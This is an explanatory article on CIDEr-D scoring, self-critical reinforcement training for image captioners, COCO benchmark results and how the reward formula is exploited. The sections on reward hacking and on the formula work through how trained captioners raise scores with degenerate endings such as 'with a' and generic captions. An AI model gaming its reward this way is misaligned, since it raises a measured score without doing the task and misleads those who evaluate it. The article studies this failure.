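# CIDEr optimization in image captioning and the degenerate captions it produced

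## Image captioning, the CIDEr score and self-critical training

Image captioning is the use of a computer to generate a sentence describing a photograph. Since about 2014, most captioning systems have been neural networks trained on photographs paired with human-written captions. Researchers rank these systems mainly by automatic scores because human judging is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. One such score, CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), measures how closely a caption agrees with several human captions of the same image.

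*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used the CIDEr score as a training signal. A network first learns from human captions in the usual way, and reinforcement learning then trains it to produce captions that score highly on CIDEr. Benchmark scores rose sharply, and the method soon became standard. But many of the resulting models ended captions mid-phrase, on words such as "with a", used a smaller vocabulary, and described different photographs in the same terms. This case is easier to study than most similar ones because the reward is a short published formula that anyone can compute.

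### How a captioner produces a sentence

A typical captioner of this period uses two neural networks. A convolutional network, a type suited to images, turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into words, one at a time. Karpathy and Li (2014) built a simple version in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*. Its vocabulary is fixed in advance. For the main benchmark, it consists of the 8,791 words that occur at least five times in the training captions, plus an end token.

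The network begins a caption with a start token. At each step it takes in the previous word and its internal state, a running summary of the image and the words so far, and computes a number for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks an entry, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats until it picks the end token or reaches a cap on length. Because the end token is an entry in the vocabulary, it competes with words such as "a", "with" and "dog" for probability at every step.

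There are several ways to choose each word. Taking the most probable word each time gives the greedy caption. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities gives a sampled caption, which varies from one draw to the next. The greedy caption need not be the most probable sentence, since the most probable word at one step can lead to improbable continuations. Many systems therefore use beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial captions at each step and extends them all.

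### COCO and its reference captions

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Microsoft COCO Captions (COCO). To build it, Chen, Fang and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015) searched Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories and for types of scene, so that the photographs would show several objects in their natural surroundings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote five captions for each image. They were asked to use at least eight words, describe all the important parts of the scene, and avoid beginning with "There is". They were also asked to leave out unimportant details, proper names, anything a person in the picture might say, and guesses about what happened before or after. These rules probably make the five captions for an image more alike, which suits a score based on agreement.

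The score compares a model's output with these human-written captions, called reference captions. COCO's original release had 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. Chen and colleagues gathered 40 references instead of five for 5,000 of the test images. They kept all the test references private to reduce the risk of overfitting, and set up a server where researchers could submit captions for scoring.

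For everyday work, researchers needed a test set they could score on their own machines. Most used Karpathy and Li's division of the data, called the "Karpathy split". It pools the 123,287 training and validation images and sets aside 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, which leaves 113,287 for training. A CIDEr figure in a captioning paper usually refers to those 5,000 test images unless the paper mentions the server.

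### Cross-entropy training

The ordinary way to train a captioner is to show it an image and a human caption, and to raise the probability it assigns to each word of that caption given the words before it. For a caption $w_1, \dots, w_T$ of an image $I$, where $w_T$ is the end token, the quantity to minimize is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gave the next human word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave it 0.05, the word adds 3.0.

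The loss does not depend on the meanings of words. When the human wrote "sofa", probability assigned to "couch" raises the loss exactly as much as probability assigned to "giraffe". But the same image appears again with its other captions, one of which may well contain "couch", so over time the network learns to spread its probability across the ways people describe such scenes. In principle the loss is lowest when the network's distribution over captions matches the human one, including rare wordings, which is not true of a reward based on consensus.

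In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized cross-entropy training on two grounds. First, during training the network predicts each word from the preceding words of a human-written text, but in use it predicts from words it generated itself. Because it hasn't been trained to recover from its own mistakes, they accumulate, a problem usually called exposure bias. Second, the loss is computed word by word, while researchers judge the finished sentence by a score such as BLEU, an n-gram measure from machine translation. A network can improve on one without improving much on the other. Both criticisms suggest having the network generate whole captions during training and scoring those.

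### The CIDEr score

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) based their score on an observation about human judges: "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." Asked to choose the better of two descriptions, people often favour the longer one, even if few of them would have written it. Vedantam and colleagues chose to measure human-likeness, scoring a caption by how closely it resembles what most people write about the image. They did not have to decide how to weigh grammar against accuracy or detail, since resemblance to human captions would reflect all three. CIDEr was therefore not designed to measure which caption a reader would find most useful.

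CIDEr starts by breaking every caption into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from one to four. "A dog on a sofa" contains the two-word n-grams "a dog", "dog on", "on a" and "a sofa". In the original version, a stemmer first reduces words to their roots, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all become "fish".

Each n-gram then gets a weight. Let $h_k(s)$ be the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in caption $s$, let $M$ be the number of images in the collection, and let $d_k$ be the number of images with at least one reference that contains $k$. The weight is

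$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log\frac{M}{d_k}.$$

The fraction is the term frequency, the n-gram's share of the caption. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, or IDF weight. It gives less weight to common phrases, on the assumption that they carry little information about what a particular photograph shows. If the collection is the 113,287 training images of the Karpathy split, an n-gram that occurs in only one image's references has an IDF weight of 11.6 (with natural logarithms). The weight falls to 9.3 for ten images, 0.69 for half of the images, and zero for all of them.

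The weights for all n-grams of length $n$ form a long vector, mostly zeros, which we can write $\mathbf{g}^n(c)$ for the candidate caption $c$ and $\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)$ for the $j$-th of its $m$ references. CIDEr compares two such vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they share no weighted n-gram, and averages over the references:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

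The final score is the unweighted average of $\mathrm{CIDEr}_1$ to $\mathrm{CIDEr}_4$. Longer n-grams are included to capture grammar, since single-word matches don't depend on word order.

Suppose the candidate caption is "a dog on a sofa" and one reference is "a brown dog sleeps on a sofa", with made-up IDF weights of 0 for "a", 1 for "on", 3 for "dog" and "brown", 4 for "sofa" and 5 for "sleeps". The term-frequency denominators cancel in the cosine, so for single words the candidate's vector has entries 3, 1 and 4, and the reference's has those entries plus 3 and 5. The dot product is 26, the lengths of the vectors are 5.10 and 7.75, and the cosine is 0.66. The two captions share no four-word n-grams, so their similarity at that length is zero. A good caption can get most of its score from short n-grams.

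CIDEr averages over reference captions, so the score depends on how many there are. Vedantam and colleagues concluded that five were too few to establish how most people would describe an image, and they collected 50 per image for their own test sets. On those sets, CIDEr's rankings matched human judgments of consensus in 84% of caption pairs. COCO's training images have only five references each, so a reward computed during training is a rough estimate of that consensus.

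### CIDEr-D and the defences against gaming

Vedantam and colleagues also expected trouble. They warned that someone who optimized a system for their score might get sentences with high marks that people would judge poor, and they proposed a hardened version, CIDEr-D, which the COCO server adopted. Its formula for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$\mathrm{CIDEr\text{-}D}_n(c) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}} \cdot \frac{\min\!\big(\mathbf{g}^n(c),\mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\big)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert},$$

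where $l(\cdot)$ is the length of a caption in words and $\sigma = 6$. As before, the final score is the average over $n$ from one to four.

CIDEr-D drops the stemming. With stemming, a caption could use the wrong tense, or a singular for a plural, and lose nothing.

The exponential is a Gaussian length penalty. Under the original metric, a long caption could sometimes score higher by repeating the model's highest-confidence words, so the penalty reduces the score when a caption's length differs from the reference's. With $\sigma = 6$, a caption two words shorter or longer than the reference keeps 95% of its similarity, one six words off keeps 61%, and one twelve words off keeps 14%.

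With only a length penalty, a system can still raise its score by repeating the words it is most confident about until the caption is as long as the references. The minimum in the numerator therefore caps an n-gram's credit at the number of times the reference contains it. For example, a model might be confident about the dog in the earlier reference but mistake the sofa for a bed, where "bed" also has weight 4. For single words, "a dog on a bed" has a cosine of 0.25 with the reference, or 0.24 after the length penalty. "A dog dog dog on a bed" is seven words long, like the reference, so it has no length penalty, and its cosine without clipping is 0.37. The repetition thus raises the score by about half. With clipping, the two extra occurrences of "dog" add nothing to the numerator but still lengthen the candidate's vector in the denominator, so the similarity drops to 0.13.

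Chen and colleagues describe gaming as the case in which a sentence "poorly judged by humans tends to score highly with an automated metric". CIDEr-D blocks the examples of gaming that its designers had thought of. Its rank correlation with the original CIDEr was 0.94, so the defences changed little about which ordinary captions ranked highest. Optimizing directly for the formula later revealed gaps in these defences.

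The factor of 10 in the formula brings CIDEr values close to those of other metrics and makes the theoretical maximum 10, for a caption identical to every one of its references. Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per test image and got 0.854 with five references and 0.910 with forty. Captioning papers nearly always multiply scores by a further 100, so 1.137 appears as 113.7, the human score of 0.854 becomes 85.4, and the maximum is 1,000. A model at 113.7 has an average similarity to its references, after the length penalty, of only about 0.11, mainly because people describing the same image rarely use the same three or four words in a row. Many papers also write "CIDEr" when they mean CIDEr-D. From here on, CIDEr figures for COCO models are CIDEr-D scores multiplied by this further 100.

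### Self-critical sequence training

Gradient descent cannot train a model directly on CIDEr-D, because the method needs to know how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. A caption is a string of discrete words, so a tiny change in the weights either leaves the caption as it was or swaps a whole word. The score therefore has no usable gradient.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by working on the probabilities of captions, which do vary smoothly. The aim is to maximize the expected reward $E[r] = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\,r(w)$, a sum over all possible captions $w$. The reward of any given caption is a constant, so only the probabilities need differentiating, and since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ the gradient is

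$$\nabla_\theta E[r] = E\big[\,r(w^s)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)\,\big],$$

where $w^s$ is a caption sampled from the model. Nobody can sum over all captions, but one sample gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate. The recipe amounts to writing a caption, grading it, and making it more probable in proportion to the grade.

CIDEr-D is never negative, so the raw reward would push up the probability of every sampled caption, and push harder on the better ones. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward means that captions scoring below $b$ are pushed down instead. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged (the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero) and can considerably reduce the noise.

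Ranzato and colleagues had already applied REINFORCE to text generation tasks, including COCO captioning. They used BLEU and the summarization score ROUGE as rewards. Their method, MIXER, switched from cross-entropy to REINFORCE a few words at a time, starting from the end of the sentence, and used a small learned regressor to estimate the baseline.

Rennie and colleagues kept REINFORCE and discarded the regressor. For each image their method produces two captions from the current model: a sampled caption $w^s$ and the greedy caption $\hat{w}$. It scores both against the references and uses the greedy caption's score as the baseline:

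$$\nabla_\theta E[r] \approx \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

Self-critical sequence training (SCST) uses the score of the model's own test-time output as a baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below it. A caption that scores the same as the baseline has no effect.

For a single step $t$ in the caption, let $z_t$ be the numbers that go into the softmax. The gradient of the loss, which is minus the expected reward, is then

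$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} \approx \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid w^s_1, \dots, w^s_{t-1}, I) - \mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{w^s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 at the sampled word and zeros elsewhere. Apart from the leading factor it is the gradient of cross-entropy training. As Ranzato and colleagues pointed out for their own version, the sampled word plays the part that the human word used to play, and the reward determines whether the model should move toward it or away from it.

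Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.10 and a sampled caption scores 1.30, a difference of 0.20. At one step in the sampled caption, the model gave "sofa", "bed" and "chair" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it sampled "bed". The gradient of the loss with respect to the three softmax inputs is 0.20 times (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), or (0.10, −0.14, 0.04). Moving against this gradient with a step size of 1, which is far larger than those used in practice, lowers the input for "sofa" by 0.10, raises the input for "bed" by 0.14 and lowers the input for "chair" by 0.04. If the sampled caption had scored 0.90, the update would have lowered the input for "bed" and raised the other two by the same amounts.

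| Word | Probability before | After, if the sample scored 1.30 | After, if the sample scored 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.50 | 0.457 | 0.541 |
| bed (sampled) | 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.255 |
| chair | 0.20 | 0.194 | 0.204 |

The factor of 0.20 applies to the whole caption. As *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) explains, the update rewards or penalizes every token of a sampled caption equally, including the end token. If "bed" was wrong but a lucky phrase elsewhere raised the score, the update still makes "bed" more probable. Such accidents should average out over many samples, but any habit that reliably raises the score of a whole caption, even slightly, will be reinforced repeatedly.

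Expected reward also has a different optimum from cross-entropy. A model maximizes expected reward by putting all of its probability on the highest-scoring caption for each image. The objective does not reward the variety of human wording that the model learned from cross-entropy training.

SCST needs cross-entropy training first. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of ten words or more, a network with random weights almost never produces a caption that earns any reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge on its own in a reasonable time. The standard practice is therefore to train in two stages. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) trained a captioner for 8 passes through the data with cross-entropy and then for 20 with CIDEr-D as the reward. They also found that implementations differ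 on whether the end token counts in that reward, which greatly affects how captions end.

Later work mainly changed the baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, sampled five captions per image and compared each with the average score of the other four, which removed the need for a greedy caption and made the gradient less noisy. On one widely used model, this gave a CIDEr of 123.9, against 122.7 for SCST with the greedy baseline. Replacing the greedy caption with a single extra sample did slightly worse, at 122.1, because the score of one random caption varies too much. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) also looks for an alternative to comparing one sample with one greedy caption. All of these methods use the same reward, so a fault in CIDEr-D would affect them all.

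### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving the purpose the reward stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms, including "reward gaming" and "specification gaming". It traces the phenomenon to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

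Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, the stand-in that training actually uses, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average true and proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, which here means a captioner with a particular set of weights. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

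$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

By this standard almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Proving that CIDEr-D is hackable in this sense would therefore show very little. Whether training moves toward the bad captions, and how far, matters more. Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while and then falls as the proxy keeps rising. Under SCST, a captioner can improve at one point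 in a run and get worse at another, or improve in some respects while getting worse in others.

Another difficulty is that nobody has specified the true reward for captions. People want captions to be accurate and readable, and often specific enough that they would not fit many other photographs. Any claim that a model hacked CIDEr-D therefore needs other evidence of caption quality, such as human ratings.

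*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses broader wording that covers policies that exploit omissions or artifacts in a measure, and it counts under-investment in qualities the measure leaves out as a form of reward hacking. A caption that stops at "with a" because the fragment earns extra matches exploits an artifact of the formula. A caption that is true but would fit any street scene is a better candidate for under-investment. Neither requires intent, since in SCST the network never has access to the formula or the references. It receives only a single number for each sampled caption, which is used to compute the gradient that updates its weights.

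## Benchmark results: how far the scores rose

Before self-critical training, the best CIDEr score on the COCO server was 104.9. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* raised it by 9%, to 114.7, with an ensemble that combined the predictions of four copies of one captioner with different random starting points. The server's other metrics changed much less. BLEU-4, which counts matching n-grams of up to four words, went from 34.3 to 35.2, and METEOR, another score from machine translation, went from 26.6 to 27.0, both increases of less than 3%.

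The previous record belonged to a different system, so the server result does not isolate the effect of the reward. Rennie and colleagues measured that effect by comparing the same networks before and after SCST. Their simplest captioner, FC-2K, compresses the photograph into a single list of 2,048 numbers. With greedy decoding, it scored 90.9 on the Karpathy test images after cross-entropy training and 106.3 after SCST, a gain of 15.4 points. Beam search raised the cross-entropy model's score to 94.0 but did not improve the SCST model's score, so the gain is 12.3 points when each model uses its better decoding method.

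Beam search probably stopped helping because SCST had made the model assign much higher probabilities to the words it chose. Rennie and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a boat in an unlikely place. After cross-entropy training, an ensemble of their stronger, attention-based captioners produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", with a typical word probability of about 0.29. After SCST, the same kind of ensemble correctly produced "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building", with a typical word probability of about 0.82. The FC-2K ensemble's captions were wrong both before and after SCST.

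Most of the gain came from the reward and relatively little from the self-critical baseline. With CIDEr as the reward, FC-2K scored 101.9 under MIXER without a baseline, 104.9 under MIXER with its learned baseline, and 106.3 under SCST.

### One captioner trained on each metric

Rennie and colleagues also trained FC-2K on each of the four metrics in turn and scored every version on all four, using greedy captions.

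| Training reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

Each version scored best on the metric it was trained on. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores. Training on BLEU raised BLEU-4 by 4.6 points but CIDEr by only 3.5. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing gaps, was a better all-round reward than BLEU. Training on it gave a CIDEr score of 97.7 and a BLEU-4 score nearly as high as training on CIDEr did.

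Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points and pushed every other score below its starting level. Compared with training on CIDEr, which brought METEOR to 25.5, it produced a METEOR score only 0.4 points higher and a CIDEr score 25.8 points lower. A plausible cause is that METEOR gives recall more weight than precision, so a model can gain by adding words that might match a reference.

Rennie and colleagues tried training on several metrics at once but could not beat the overall performance of the model trained on CIDEr alone. They therefore chose CIDEr, which they wrote "lifts the performance of all other metrics considerably". This is a reasonable argument for choosing among the four metrics, but all of them measure overlap with the same reference captions, so their scores could rise together even if the captions did not improve.

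### How the second stage became standard

Other groups took up the method within months. In *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Zhang, Sung and colleagues (2017) rebuilt SCST on their own image features and tested it on 4,051 held-out COCO images. Cross-entropy training scored 100.7 and SCST scored 114.0. Their own variant, in which a second network learns to predict the reward a partial caption will receive, scored 116.2. Adding attention and memory components to the cross-entropy model raised its score only to 105.7, so changing the reward raised the score more than these two changes to the architecture did.

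With gains this large, results from a paper that skipped the second stage would have looked well behind. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) introduced Up-Down, a captioner that attends to regions proposed by an object detector, and included CIDEr-trained results "for fair comparison with recent work". *Attention on Attention for Image Captioning* (2019), which introduced AoANet, likewise compared models that had all been trained in both stages. By 2023, Hu and colleagues were describing cross-entropy followed by SCST as the standard training practice. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023), which applied REINFORCE to several vision tasks, called CIDEr training an established technique and repeated it "for completeness".

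From about 2020, large-scale pretraining changed the scores again. A pretrained captioner learns from millions or billions of image-text pairs before training on COCO. *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* (2021) compares several such captioners, including VinVL. *GIT* (2022) and *OFA* (2022) describe later ones, and OFA topped the COCO leaderboard by the end of May 2022. *Dual-Stream Collaborative Transformer for Image Captioning* (2026) presents DSCT, a recent captioner of the older kind, whose caption training uses COCO alone. The scores below are for single models on the Karpathy test images. Att2all is one of the attention-based captioners of Rennie and colleagues.

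| Model | Year | Cross-entropy | After CIDEr training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2all | 2016 | 99.4 | 114.0 | 14.6 |
| Up-Down | 2017 | 113.5 | 120.1 | 6.6 |
| AoANet | 2019 | 119.8 | 129.8 | 10.0 |
| VinVL | 2021 | 130.8 | 140.9 | 10.1 |
| GIT | 2022 | 144.8 | 151.1 | 6.3 |
| OFA | 2022 | 145.3 | 154.9 | 9.6 |
| DSCT | 2026 | 123.6 | 137.6 | 14.0 |

The size of the gain depends partly on the procedure. Rennie and colleagues stopped Att2all's cross-entropy training early to leave it more room to explore, which probably makes its gain look larger. Up-Down had only one pass of CIDEr training, with samples drawn from captions found by beam search. In *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) re-ran another attention-based captioner, which scored 102.1 with cross-entropy training and 112.7 with CIDEr training, a gain of 10.6.

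### What architecture and pretraining contributed

CIDEr training accounts for little of the rise after 2017. From Up-Down to OFA, the score after CIDEr training rose by 34.8 points and the score after cross-entropy training alone rose by 31.8, so OFA would have been far ahead without any reinforcement learning. CIDEr training produced a one-time jump when it was introduced, and later models each gained a similar amount from it over increasingly high cross-entropy scores.

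The Up-Down experiments also tested the captioner without its object detector, so the effects of architecture and reward can be compared directly. That version scored 105.4 under cross-entropy and 111.1 after CIDEr training. Adding detected regions raised these scores by 8.1 and 9.0 points, respectively. CIDEr training added 5.7 points without the regions and 6.6 with them. The two improvements were nearly independent, and the architecture contributed somewhat more.

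Pretraining contributed even more. *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning* lists scores under cross-entropy alone of 130.8 for VinVL, pretrained on 5.65 million examples; 135.7 for its own large model, LEMON, pretrained on about 200 million; and 142.6 for SimVLM, pretrained on 1.8 billion. These models differ in other ways, so the trend is only suggestive. But DSCT, which had nine more years of architectural ideas to draw on than Up-Down but no comparable pretraining, reached only 123.6 under cross-entropy. CIDEr training still helped models with better pretraining. OFA's five sizes scored from 119.0 to 145.3 under cross-entropy, and all five gained between 8.5 and 10.3 points from CIDEr training.

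Averages across the literature can overstate how much the reward raised scores. The 2021 survey *From Show to Tell* gives an average CIDEr of 92.3 for methods that used only cross-entropy and 125.1 for methods that added reinforcement learning. The 32.8-point gap is more than twice the largest gain in the table above, probably because many of the cross-entropy-only methods were older and weaker in other respects.

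### Training rewards in 2025 and 2026

The leading captioners no longer train on CIDEr. An early example was *CoCa* (2022), a pretrained model whose developers left out CIDEr training "for simplicity". It scored 143.6, close to the 145.5 that the largest LEMON model reached after CIDEr training. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that state-of-the-art captioners are now typically large vision-language models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate captions written by people or other models.

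The task has also changed, as users of these models often want a detailed paragraph. Xing and colleagues consider rewards based on reference overlap, such as BLEU and ROUGE, poorly suited to long captions. CIDEr-D with COCO's references is an extreme case. Its length penalty cuts the similarity score between a 40-word description and a 10-word reference to less than a hundred-thousandth of its value, however accurate the description is.

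Reinforcement learning has returned to captioning with rewards other than CIDEr. Xing and colleagues reward a caption according to how many questions about the image a text-only language model can answer from it. *BalCapRL* (2026) uses language and vision-language models to judge whether a caption's statements are correct, complete and well written. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) lists other rewards, including how well an image can be regenerated from its caption. But Xing and colleagues found that captioners exploit model-based judges by writing too much or too little, and *CCCaption* (2026) names verbosity and severe hallucination among the side effects of reinforcement learning.

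Researchers still use CIDEr training in conventional COCO work, such as DSCT, and in specialized fields. *HIMEC* (2026), for example, applies SCST after cross-entropy training to a system that describes changes between satellite or aerial images.

CIDEr has also served as a reward for testing newer algorithms. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, Xu Liang tried GRPO, which DeepSeek developed to train language models. For each image, GRPO samples a group of captions (five in this case), subtracts the group's average reward from each caption's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. Luo's variant of SCST was already built on comparing captions within a group, but the update limit and the drift penalty were new to this line of work.

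Liang used a small captioner with a single decoder layer. Its CIDEr on COCO was 84.3 after cross-entropy training, 97.6 after SCST and 100.0 after GRPO. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, stayed at 16.4 under SCST and rose to 17.1 under GRPO. On Flickr8k, a dataset of 8,000 images, SCST raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6 while METEOR fell from 17.2 to 16.4 and SPICE from 10.9 to 10.6. GRPO improved all three. SCST runs on Flickr8k also occasionally collapsed, with validation scores dropping suddenly.

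Liang states that GRPO improves diversity because it samples several captions per image and stays close to its reference model, but reports no measure of diversity. All eight scores compare captions with reference captions. The penalty for drifting from the reference model might preserve some variety, but drawing more samples during training does not do so by itself, since the reward is the same.

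### Scoring a model on its own reward

The gains on the leaderboard carry over to new images. SCST uses only the references of training images, so a model cannot reach 114.7 by memorizing those of the test images. A high score shows that the model has learned to write captions that CIDEr scores highly. Those captions may describe the images better or merely fit the formula better. Either would raise the score, so a high score does not indicate which has happened.

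Of FC-2K's five versions, the one trained on METEOR scored highest on METEOR and lowest on every other metric, so a ranking by METEOR alone would have hidden its poor results on the rest. By contrast, CIDEr training usually also raised SPICE, which was not the reward: from 19.2 to 20.0 in the re-run by Gao and colleagues, from 20.3 to 21.4 for Up-Down, and from 24.8 to 26.6 for OFA. Liang's flat SPICE result is unusual.

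Up-Down improved unevenly across the SPICE categories. Its score for objects rose from 37.1 to 39.1 and its score for counting nearly tripled, from 6.5 to 18.4, but colour fell from 12.7 to 11.4 and size from 4.5 to 3.2. A reader would notice better object recognition and counting, so the gain in CIDEr was not all an artifact. However, SPICE relies on the same references as CIDEr and does not directly measure whether a sentence is well formed.

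Small differences between leading models are especially hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues put the best results of 2019 and 2020 at 129.6 and 131.4, a difference of 1.8 points, and found that captions ending mid-phrase could raise a score by up to 4.1 points. Comparison with human captions does not resolve this either, since even FC-2K scored 90.9 before any reinforcement learning, above the human score of 85.4 reported by Chen and colleagues.

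## What the CIDEr formula rewards

The CIDEr formula is short enough that we can work out by hand how a worse caption can earn a higher score. Its arithmetic almost entirely explains the captions that break off mid-phrase. Captions that are complete but would fit many photographs are harder to explain, because they may result as much from how reinforcement learning searches for better captions as from the formula.

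### A caption that gains from "with a"

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that a captioner trained with SCST described one image as "a tall building with a clock tower with a", which scored 160.1. The paper also shows a caption with such an ending outscoring the same caption without it. A smaller example, with invented references and weights, shows where the extra points come from.

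Suppose the model's caption is "a tall clock tower", and the IDF weight is 0 for "a", 1 for other function words and for runs of function words such as "with a", and 4 for every n-gram that contains a content word. (On the Karpathy training images, a weight of 4 would mean that the n-gram appears in the references of about one image in 55.) The table gives the caption's CIDEr-D score against each reference separately, with and without "with a" added. These scores do not yet include the end token.

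| Reference | "a tall clock tower" | "a tall clock tower with a" |
|---|---|---|
| a clock tower with a small red roof | 150 | 380 |
| a tall brick building with a clock tower | 248 | 282 |
| a church with a clock tower | 224 | 234 |
| a tall clock tower at night | 690 | 587 |
| a large clock tower over the old city | 149 | 167 |
| **Average** | **292** | **330** |

The fragment adds 38 points and raises the caption's score against four of the five references. These toy scores are far above real ones because the invented references are so similar to each other.

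Part of the gain comes from extra matches. The shorter caption and the reference with the red roof have only one two-word n-gram in common, "clock tower". For two-word n-grams, their dot product is 16, the caption's vector has length 6.93 and the reference's has length 9.85, so the cosine is 0.23. Adding "with a" to the caption creates two more matches, "tower with" and "with a". The dot product rises to 33 while the caption's vector lengthens only to 8.06, so the cosine rises to 0.42. The longer caption also matches this reference on "clock tower with", "tower with a" and "clock tower with a", while the shorter one had no three- or four-word matches.

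The fragment also lengthens the caption's own vector, which lowers the score. The reference "A tall clock tower at night" contains the whole of the shorter caption, so the fragment adds no new matches. The caption now has three four-word n-grams instead of one, and only one of them matches, so the cosine for four-word n-grams falls from 0.58 to 0.33. The caption's score against this reference falls by about 100 points.

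The length penalty increases the fragment's gain in this example from 10 points to 38. It multiplies the score by 0.801 when a caption is four words shorter than a reference, and by 0.946 when it is two words shorter. The reference "A large clock tower over the old city" does not contain "with", so adding the fragment slightly lowers its average similarity to the caption, from 0.186 to 0.177. The caption's score against this reference still rises, because the caption is now only two words short. The penalty is a defence against padded captions, but it applies equally to captions that are too short, so it also rewards adding filler to them.

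The size of this effect depends on how short the caption was. If the caption is one word shorter than a reference, adding two words makes it one word longer, and the length factor does not change. The fragment then raises the score only if it adds enough n-gram matches.

Clipping does not help here because the caption contains "with" only once, as do three of the references. In the caption from Guo and colleagues, the second "with a" earns no extra credit against references that contain the phrase only once. It can still bring the caption closer to the references in length and create new n-grams, such as "tower with a", that clipping does not affect.

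The underlying weakness, as Hu and colleagues describe it, is that CIDEr rewards n-grams from well-formed references without checking the sentence as a whole, so a caption tends to be correct only locally. For example, every run of up to four words in the unfinished caption "a tall clock tower with a" could come from a human caption.

### Why the caption stops at "a"

A model that has written "with a" could go on to name an object, but under the same weights, ending the caption in "with a flag" when no reference mentions a flag lowers the score from 330 to 294. The article "a" has no weight by itself, but the noun and the longer n-grams it creates each have a weight of 4, so a wrong guess lengthens the caption's vector without adding any matches.

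Even a correct noun can lower the score. One reference mentions a roof, but "a tall clock tower with a roof" scores only 305. The fragment gets credit for a common phrase without the risk that the next word will lower the score.

This ranking changes if the reward treats the end token as a word at the end of the caption and of every reference. The token by itself has an IDF weight of zero because it occurs in the references of every image. Hu and colleagues write that its weight exceeds that of function words, which cannot be true of the token alone. It affects the score through longer n-grams, such as "tower" followed by the end token. That n-gram occurs in two of the five references, and the complete caption now gets credit for matching them.

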